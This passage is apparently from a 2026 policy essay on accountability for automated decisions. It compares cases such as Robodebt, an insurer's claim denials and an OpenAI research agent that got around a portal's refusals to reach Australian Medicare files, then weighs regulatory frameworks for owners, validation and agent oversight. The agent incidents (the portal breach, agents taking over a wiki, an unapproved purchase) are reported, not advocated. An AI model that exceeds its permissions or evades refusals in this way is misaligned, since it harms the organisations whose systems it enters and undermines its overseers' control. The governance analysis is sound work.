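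Others had raised concerns before the families did. In 2022 the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a non-profit that helps patients, criticised the use of such tools in coverage decisions. That year the federal health department's inspector general also found that, in a 2019 sample, 13% of the advance requests that private Medicare insurers refused met Medicare's own coverage rules. In October 2024 a Senate subcommittee that had obtained internal documents reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of the process in those years, but the figures alone don't show that the software caused the rise.

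### Files on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending opened files belonging to an Australian government agency, and the agency did not notice. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around refusals when it requested data from a statistics portal, which had rejected some of its requests. Researchers use the portal for aggregate data from the Medicare health scheme. The agent obtained health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says its review found no evidence of access to patient records, and ministers described the impact as minor.

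This event differed from the other three because nobody refused a claim or raised a debt, and the agent belonged to an outside company. The investigator's questions still apply, but the answers are strange. OpenAI's staff chose the research task, but nobody decided that the agent should enter the portal. The agent had no authority from Services Australia to read those files, and no person stopped it.

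OpenAI evidently had records of the run, because it could later describe what the agent had done, but nobody seems to have read them for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails tabled in parliament on 23 November, gives the sequence of events in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal before dawn (18 June in the United States) |
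| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia at 2.42am |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep, about 35 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, rates the impact "low" and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
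| 24 September | The government announces it |

The agency's own monitoring had no reported role in discovering the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also look at why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

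Kwon apologised at the hearing and gave two reasons for the delay. The company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the agency, and staff had seen the matter as technical, so they wrote to technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Treating the matter as technical kept the incident from people with the authority to ask who had allowed an unsupervised agent onto the internet. Both reasons are ordinary, though, and an engineer who found a weakness in another organisation's website would probably write to the same address. Services Australia's staff similarly rated the incident by what the agent had taken, and the briefing for their minister called it low impact, with no regulatory implications.

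No outside body could have forced an earlier answer. Jose reported for Reuters in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the inquiry they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a press report reposted by HeadTopics. The government has since promised to make reporting mandatory.

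### From the first warning to the admission

The delays are hard to compare because a warning can be anything from a legal opinion to an entry in a security log. The table uses an early, well-documented warning for each case, though others may have come before it.

| Case | Early warning | Public admission | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Departmental lawyers, December 2014 | November 2019 | 4 years 11 months |
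| MiDAS | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | December 2016 | 20 months |
| nH Predict | Patients' advocates, 2022 | None, since the company denies the claim | Open |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's security team, August 2026 | September 2026 | 6 weeks |

In the case of the unlawful welfare cancellations, 17 months passed between the outside lawyers' warning and the secretary's account to the Senate, a delay that falls between those for MiDAS and the Medicare portal.

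These cases do not show that companies with AI agents admit mistakes faster than governments with old software. OpenAI had recently been in the news over the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and was already searching its records for similar events. It also had little to gain from the files. Robodebt was supposed to save the government money, so admitting the error meant giving up the savings and repaying people. Michigan collected penalties, and an insurer saves money on every denial that nobody appeals. The more an organisation gains from a mistake, the less an outsider can infer from its delay about how hard the mistake was to find.

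Like Air Canada after the chatbot ruling, the organisations in the two welfare cases and possibly the insurance case could settle with the person who complained and leave the system unchanged. Carney set aside individual debts while the program went on producing others, and Michigan's claimants won individual appeals. Successful appeals can be a useful warning to the organisation, but somebody has to count them and look for what they have in common. When a human officer made the decision, a tribunal loss might embarrass that officer or a team leader, but in an automated process it can end with a clerk correcting one account.

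The organisations also left the investigating to the affected people, who had to find payslips, answer a questionnaire they had never seen, or appeal while recovering from a broken leg. Nobody at Services Australia knew about the agent, so they could not have complained about it.

Outsiders did not always need access to the software. Carney and Amato's lawyers needed only the formula, because the mistake, using an average, was visible on paper. In the nH Predict case, the families know the prediction exists but need the company's files to find out what doctors did with it. Almost everything the public knows about the agent's behaviour in the portal case first came from OpenAI. This pattern fits Solozobov's ordering, in which fixed rules are the easiest to reconstruct and groups of agents the hardest, but four cases with such different facts are weak evidence for it.

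### The faults that never become public

These four cases can't show how often outsiders are the first to find a fault. Suppose 100 organisations each have a serious fault in an automated system. Internal staff might find 90 of the faults and fix them without telling anyone, while outsiders find the other 10. Or internal staff might find none, and outsiders 10. A researcher who collects public cases would see 10 faults in either scenario, all found by outsiders.

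The fifth premise is that people notice the gap mainly when an outsider asks who decided. Public scandals can show that this happens and how, but they provide almost no evidence that it is the main way people notice the gap.

Larger collections have the same weakness. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) covers 480 AI incidents and compares compliance by how each one came to light. In 77.1% of them, it found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. But the incidents come from different countries, so many of the organisations may never have had that duty. A company may also monitor its system carefully and publish nothing about it. For this reason, the study treats missing documents separately from proven failures, but it argues that both weaken public accountability.

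OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how much can stay hidden. Earlier in the year, a group of its agents took over a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

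By the October hearing, OpenAI's search had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, covering agent tests back to November 2025, according to Information Age and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing similar on Australian government websites. Companies rarely publish searches that find nothing, and this one became public only because a committee was asking, but outsiders cannot check the result.

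The affected organisation may also prefer silence. Tabled messages show that on 18 September, Services Australia's security chief told the minister's office he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He may have wanted time to secure the portal. But if both sides had stayed silent, the incident would have been another fault that an organisation finds internally and never discloses.

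### Organisations that found the fault first

In some documented cases, staff found the problem before any outsider did. Amazon built an experimental tool to rank job applicants, and in 2015 its engineers noticed that it marked down women's applications for technical jobs. They edited the program but couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The public learned of this in October 2018, when Reuters reported it, citing five unnamed people. Amazon's staff had checked the tool's rankings for more than accuracy on past hires, and its managers were willing to abandon the project. The tool was also still an experiment, which made it easier to stop.

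In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, LinkedIn engineers Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) explain how they measured whether recruiters' search results reflected the mix of men and women among qualified candidates, and then changed the ranking. The change nearly tripled the number of searches that returned representative results, without affecting the company's business measures. LinkedIn chose to publish this work partly to advertise its engineering, and a company is much more likely to publish a fix that doesn't hurt its business.

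One lender in ASIC's review picked up odd credit scores through its own weekly monitoring. DEWR's IT staff also found one of the welfare penalty errors themselves, but the error went unfixed for more than three years.

The successful cases share fairly ordinary arrangements. Staff decided beforehand what counted as a normal or fair result and regularly compared the system's output with it, and whoever saw a difference could reach somebody with the power to change the system. The insurer could do the same by setting an expected closure rate of 4% at launch and asking the claims manager to explain any month above 5%. Under that rule, the phone app would have prompted that question within weeks.

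OpenAI has moved in this direction since the summer. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The alarm covers only behaviour that somebody thought to define as wrong. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI reported another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the Medicare portal, but by then a parliamentary committee was watching the company.

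## Whether existing frameworks need applying, extending or replacing

OpenAI could choose when to tell Services Australia about the breach of the Medicare portal, because no law required it to report the breach at all. People who want clearer duties for automated systems disagree about where those duties should come from. Some think the existing rules would be enough if regulators and boards applied them to software. Others would extend the frameworks organisations already have, mainly by adding named owners, lists of systems and monitoring after launch. A third group thinks automated decisions, especially those made by AI agents, need their own framework.

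### Rules that already name a manager

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority favours applying existing frameworks. It has said it doesn't plan to write extra rules for AI, and it relies partly on the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Firms must give the regulator a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. In a bank or large insurer, a senior manager must be responsible for every activity.

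Suppose the insurer with the claims-triage system were British, and it broke the FCA's rules by closing claims as it did. The FCA could fine the director in charge of claims if it proved that she had failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. It wouldn't matter whether a clerk or a program had closed the claims. An insurer that put no senior manager in charge of claims would break a separate rule.

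This has advantages, because the director is senior enough to stop the software and nobody has to argue about whether the triage system counts as AI. Regulators have also punished a manager over a technology project. When the British bank TSB moved to a new IT platform in 2018, many customers couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which shares the supervision of banks with the FCA, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. But that failure was easy to detect, because customers noticed it the same day. The insurer's 400 extra closures a year would look like good news to the claims director until somebody complained.

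The regime also leaves "reasonable steps" vague. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for a wait-and-see approach to AI and asked the FCA to explain how much assurance it expects from senior managers. Most British firms surveyed said they had someone accountable for AI, but only a minority claimed an in-depth understanding of the AI they bought, which suggests why the committee asked.

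American banks face a similar question about generative AI. Regulators have said that definitive guidance is impractical because the technology moves so fast, but Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still confront the risks. In Britain, when Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a law on public bodies' algorithms, ministers replied that planned data reforms and a standard for publishing details of algorithmic tools already covered his concerns, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*. By September 2025 his bill had reached the Commons but had not become law, according to the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* page.

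### Owners, lists and monitoring

Supporters of the second position accept that a senior manager is accountable on paper, but want someone closer to each system to watch it. They usually take three instruments as models. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act is binding law for organisations that use high-risk AI systems.

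| | Whom the organisation names | What those people must be able to do | If it names nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Someone to keep its AI management system in line with the standard, and someone to report on it to top management | Use the authority that top management has formally assigned | The auditor can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| NIST framework | People responsible for managing AI risks and for switching systems off; executives answer for decisions about those risks | Override or deactivate a system that strays from its intended use | Nothing |
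| AI Act, Article 26 | People to oversee each high-risk system | Understand the system's limits, override it or stop it, with the necessary training, authority and support | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The ISO roles concern the company's management of AI in general. A company could probably be certified if it had an excellent head of AI governance but nobody reviewing the claims its software has closed. The standard's annex includes controls on roles, impact assessments and monitoring, but a company may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. NIST comes closer to assigning an owner to decisions, because it recommends keeping an inventory of systems and deciding in advance who can turn a system off.

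Article 26 covers most of the four launch-day checks. An organisation must monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may not be long enough for a customer whose complaint reaches an ombudsman a year later. The article also does not make the people who oversee the system answerable for its results. An organisation could assign oversight to the reviewer who has 10.8 seconds per case, although the article's requirement that she have "support" gives her grounds to demand more time.

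These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review.

Even then, the Act will not cover many of the systems that matter most. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not deciding home insurance claims, so it probably would not cover the triage system. Its definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act would not cover Australia's unlawful welfare cancellations even if Australia adopted it word for word.

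### Fifteen years of checking bank models

In 2011, long before generative AI was in wide use, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It covered models that turn data into estimates used in decisions, such as a borrower's chance of repaying. SR 11-7 is a strong counterexample to the claim that frameworks were built only for human decisions, since most of its checks apply to the model and would make no sense applied to a loan officer.

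Its central check is independent validation, in which people who didn't build the model, don't use it and don't benefit from its approval test whether it works. They examine whether the design makes sense, for instance whether last year's customers resemble this year's. They then check that the data feeds and code still work as intended and compare the model's estimates with those of another model. Finally, they compare its predictions with what happened.

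Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a bank's 10,000 borrowers, or 300 people, will default, and 450 do. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, so chance would rarely move the total by more than about 35 either way. The bank then has to find out whether the model, its customers or the economy changed. Under the 2011 guidance, it would review every model at least once a year and validate material changes to a model before using them.

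The guidance gave the name "effective challenge" to critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. It depends on three things:

- incentives, because a validator whose bonus depends on the launch won't look very hard
- competence, including knowledge of the business as well as the mathematics
- influence, meaning the authority and standing to make somebody fix the problem

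The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested judging validators' influence by the bank's record of changing models because of validation. If validation has never led to a change, either the models needed none or the validators were too timid to press for one.

They also warned against relying on a model's users to challenge it, because users rarely object to errors in their favour. The insurer's managers, for example, had no reason to complain about extra closures that saved money.

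Every model had a model owner, with "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". Separate control staff could restrict how the business used a model, and an inventory recorded its purpose, its limits and the names of the people who built and validated it. Had the insurer followed these rules, the model owner would in effect have been its decision owner, and someone else would have had the power to stop her system. The premise that frameworks control decisions by controlling the people who make them is therefore too broad, since large American banks have for 15 years had a framework that controls the model itself.

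The counterexample has limits, though. Validators mostly ask whether an estimate is accurate and whether the bank could lose money by relying on it. A bank could use a model that predicts repayment perfectly to refuse people it has a legal duty to consider individually. The scheme also needs enough trained validators, which few insurers or welfare agencies have.

Banks that followed the procedure could still approve flawed models. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance appeared, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase began using a new model that roughly halved its reported risk. The bank's own inquiry later found that staff had entered data into the model by copying and pasting between spreadsheets, and that a formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank's model reviewers had the necessary competence but too little influence. They had approved the model, and the inquiry found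 evidence that the unit had pressured them to hurry. The unit lost about $6 billion that year.

### The 2026 rewrite

The regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and independent judgement but changes much else.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named people | A model owner with ultimate accountability, plus control staff who can restrict use | The individuals responsible for key activities, from development to monitoring |
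| Reviews | At least once a year | As often as the model's use and importance justify |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Fixed-rule software | Not mentioned by name | Excluded, unless it rests on statistical, economic or financial theory |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| If a bank doesn't comply | It falls short of what supervisors expect | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

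The definition of model risk also narrowed, from adverse consequences to adverse financial consequences. The bulletin announcing the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the regulator's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and its examiners' handbook on models.

The change may matter less for the largest banks than it appears from the table. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor control of models, and a bank with a department of validators is unlikely to dismiss its validators. But a smaller bank that wants to save money can now do without a model owner and expect no criticism for that alone.

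The regulators left out generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to apply their general risk management to these systems. They also promised to ask for public comments on AI, a request that the consultancy CRA still described as planned on 9 July (CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026)). An opinion article in American Banker contrasted the named accountability of the 2011 guidance with a bank whose agents make discriminatory decisions: "Can you name the person whose name should be on the examination finding?"

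By October, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were asking banks what limits they put on AI agents, whether they could trace an agent's decisions and how they could shut one down, according to sources cited by Reuters in *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

On 4 November the OCC published a framework for the examiners who inspect banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to the harm an agent could do, and notes that a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Mayer Brown (2026) says in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* that a bank may keep an inventory linking each use to its owner, and may set limits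 "in terms that can be tested". Examiners may count an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

This last idea improves on judging agents by their results. The marketing manager's agent that bought a $12,000 subscription may have picked a good supplier at a fair price. Under the OCC's approach, the purchase would still be a failure if her company had approved the agent only for research.

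Examiners can also consider whether the people overseeing an agent have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). This is close to asking whether reviewers can understand what they approve. But the OCC uses "may" and "could" almost throughout, creates no new requirements, and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank that makes nobody responsible for an agent breaks no rule in the framework, so any penalty would have to come from older rules on running a bank safely. The OCC says it used AI to help write the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, but it does not identify that person.

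### Why agents might need something new

The argument for a separate framework is that existing ones, according to Solozobov, assume somebody can identify a decision and who made it. When agents split a goal into tasks and hand them to one another, the decision spreads across many steps, the evidence ends up in several companies' logs, and it becomes unclear whose agent was responsible for what.

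Suppose a lender passes a loan application through six agents. One collects the applicant's payslips, another estimates her income, and the last refuses the loan. Validators test each agent separately and find it right 98% of the time. If mistakes are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the whole process is right only about 89% of the time (0.98^6), so about one applicant in nine gets a bad decision even though every agent passed its test.

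Existing guidance covers part of the problem. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to consider how models interact and to list the models inside other models. A bank following that advice would test the six agents together and find the 11% error rate. Testing is harder when the agents choose their own route, because the sequence the bank tests may not occur again.

In January 2026, Singapore's communications and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access before they launch it, and give it an identity that they can trace to a person or department. It also recommends dividing responsibility among senior leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and specifying in contracts what suppliers are responsible for. Under the framework, a person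 should have to approve actions such as payments and irreversible deletions, and organisations should check that people are still reviewing these actions and not approving them automatically.

The framework is voluntary, so an organisation that names nobody faces no penalty, though it remains legally responsible for what its agents do. Singapore also built it on a general AI framework from 2020. Solozobov likewise proposes extensions to his own record-keeping scheme, which he has not tested on working systems. Both argue for new rules on agents but keep much of the older approach of naming people, setting limits and keeping records.

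### Australia's promised law

Australia has debated a separate law for automated decisions since a royal commission investigated Robodebt. In July 2023 the commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor those decisions. The government consulted 46 groups and individuals between November 2024 and January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) page says the government will use their comments to carry out the recommendation on the legal framework.

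In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The announcement committed the government to preparing rules but did not include a draft, which probably explains why The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* could still report in September that the government had made no commitment to safeguards.

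Meanwhile, agencies were automating more difficult decisions. From November 2025, assessors of older people had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool, which turns an assessor's observations into a level of funding for home care. Assessors who thought the result was wrong couldn't override it. By July 2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, five or six per working day. A handful of experienced assessors could have decided all of these by hand, so the number of cases can't be the reason assessors had no override.

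Chaney (2026) explains in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* that a review didn't help much because the reviewer could reassess the person but then had to put the new answers through the same program. She reports that in the separate scheme for people with disabilities, even the independent tribunal could only order another assessment. This kind of appeal can correct a wrong input, but not a program that gives too little weight to dementia.

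The government also introduced a bill to let computers make "evaluative determinations" in the disability scheme, including the exercise of discretion. Edward Santow of the Human Technology Institute objected that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review. If it passes, Parliament will have expressly authorised a kind of automation that the Ombudsman's guide urges caution about.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, give people a fast right of review, and let a human oversee and override high-risk decisions (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). Under the more detailed March policy paper behind the bill, a person would be accountable for putting each high-risk system into use and for how it works. Someone with permission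 to change high-risk decisions would also have to check them. An independent body, such as the Ombudsman, would check that agencies complied, but the paper sets no penalty for an agency that names nobody for these roles.

Federal policy already requires agencies to name an accountable official for each use of AI. Chaney objects that most government automation isn't AI, including Robodebt and, probably, the aged care tool. Her proposal covers all automated systems and would have applied to the unlawful welfare cancellations. However, permission to override the system might not have helped officers who didn't know they had discretion.

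The bill had reached its second-reading speech in September, and private members' bills in Australia rarely become law without government support. The government had already changed the aged care rules so that people could correct the tool's results, but Chaney said the fix applied only to results that were "clearly incorrect". Patricia Sparrow, who runs the older people's organisation COTA Australia, criticised governments for using automated systems now and "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

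### Whether the duties change practice

New York City has tried a narrower kind of law, and its results are relevant to the debate between the three camps. Since July 2023, employers who rely heavily enough on software to score or rank job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines start at $500, and each further day of use can count as another violation.

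Auditors compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's ratio is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.50 would have complied. It also doesn't require the employer to name someone to respond to a bad result.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some will not have used such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters still made the final choice, in which case the law didn't apply. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

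New York's State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its rules on hiring software in December 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one possible violation, but state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The city investigated only after complaints and received hardly any, probably because rejected candidates seldom know that software ranked them. In Australia, the Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four said they did so, iTnews reported.

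A duty on named people has a better record, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 review of the Senior Managers regime, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and the question was about behaviour in general, not automated systems.

Evidence from similar organisations with and without a named decision owner would be the most useful, but no well-known study compares their error rates or how long their faults last. A simple comparison would mislead, because careful companies are more likely both to name owners and to have good software. A bank or agency with 100 systems could run a better test by naming owners for 50 of them, chosen at random, and for the rest a year later. During that year, it would plant the same test fault in copies of both groups' systems and count the days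 until someone reported it. If people reported the fault no sooner in the systems with owners, position two would lose much of its appeal.

### Where the positions part

Much of the argument is about what to call the changes. Chaney wants a new law, but most of its proposed contents, such as a register, a responsible person and monitoring, also appear in the frameworks that supporters of the second position want to extend. The OCC presents its advice on agents as a supplement to existing practice, though it covers much of the same material as Singapore's separate framework.

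One disagreement is over how much a named person can answer for. Under the Senior Managers regime, one claims director may answer for 300 automated systems, and even at one a day she could not review them all in a working year. She therefore has to delegate. A regulator who thinks reasonable steps include having someone watch each system is in effect extending the framework, whereas one who thinks a sensible policy is enough is not.

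People also disagree about which systems to cover. The AI Act, the 2026 bank guidance and Australia's current AI policy all leave out ordinary software that follows fixed rules, although the bank guidance still covers some that rests on statistical or financial theory. Drafters can defend the exclusion, because an agency can inspect such software line by line and a law that covered all of it would be unworkable. But fixed rules produced both Robodebt and the unlawful welfare cancellations. An organisation that appoints owners only for its AI will probably leave nobody watching its oldest systems, which may affect the most people.

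They also differ on when someone has to act. The FCA can fine a manager after a breach comes to light, and a company that expects to pay for its software's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Fines and liability work well if faults surface quickly, but not if hardly anyone appeals, as the families suing UnitedHealth allege. Duties that apply before launch don't rely on complaints, but New York's experience suggests they need inspectors.

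The dispute about agents depends on whether a company can set limits on an agent in advance that would prevent most of the harm. OpenAI's research agent went somewhere it had no permission to be, and firmer limits and monitoring under existing frameworks might have stopped it. The insurer's invoice agent closed customers' claims using permissions it had, so a permissions check would have found nothing wrong. An incident register that recorded whether each agent had exceeded its permissions would help to settle the question. If most harm comes from agents that stay within their permissions, the people who want new rules for agents have the stronger case.
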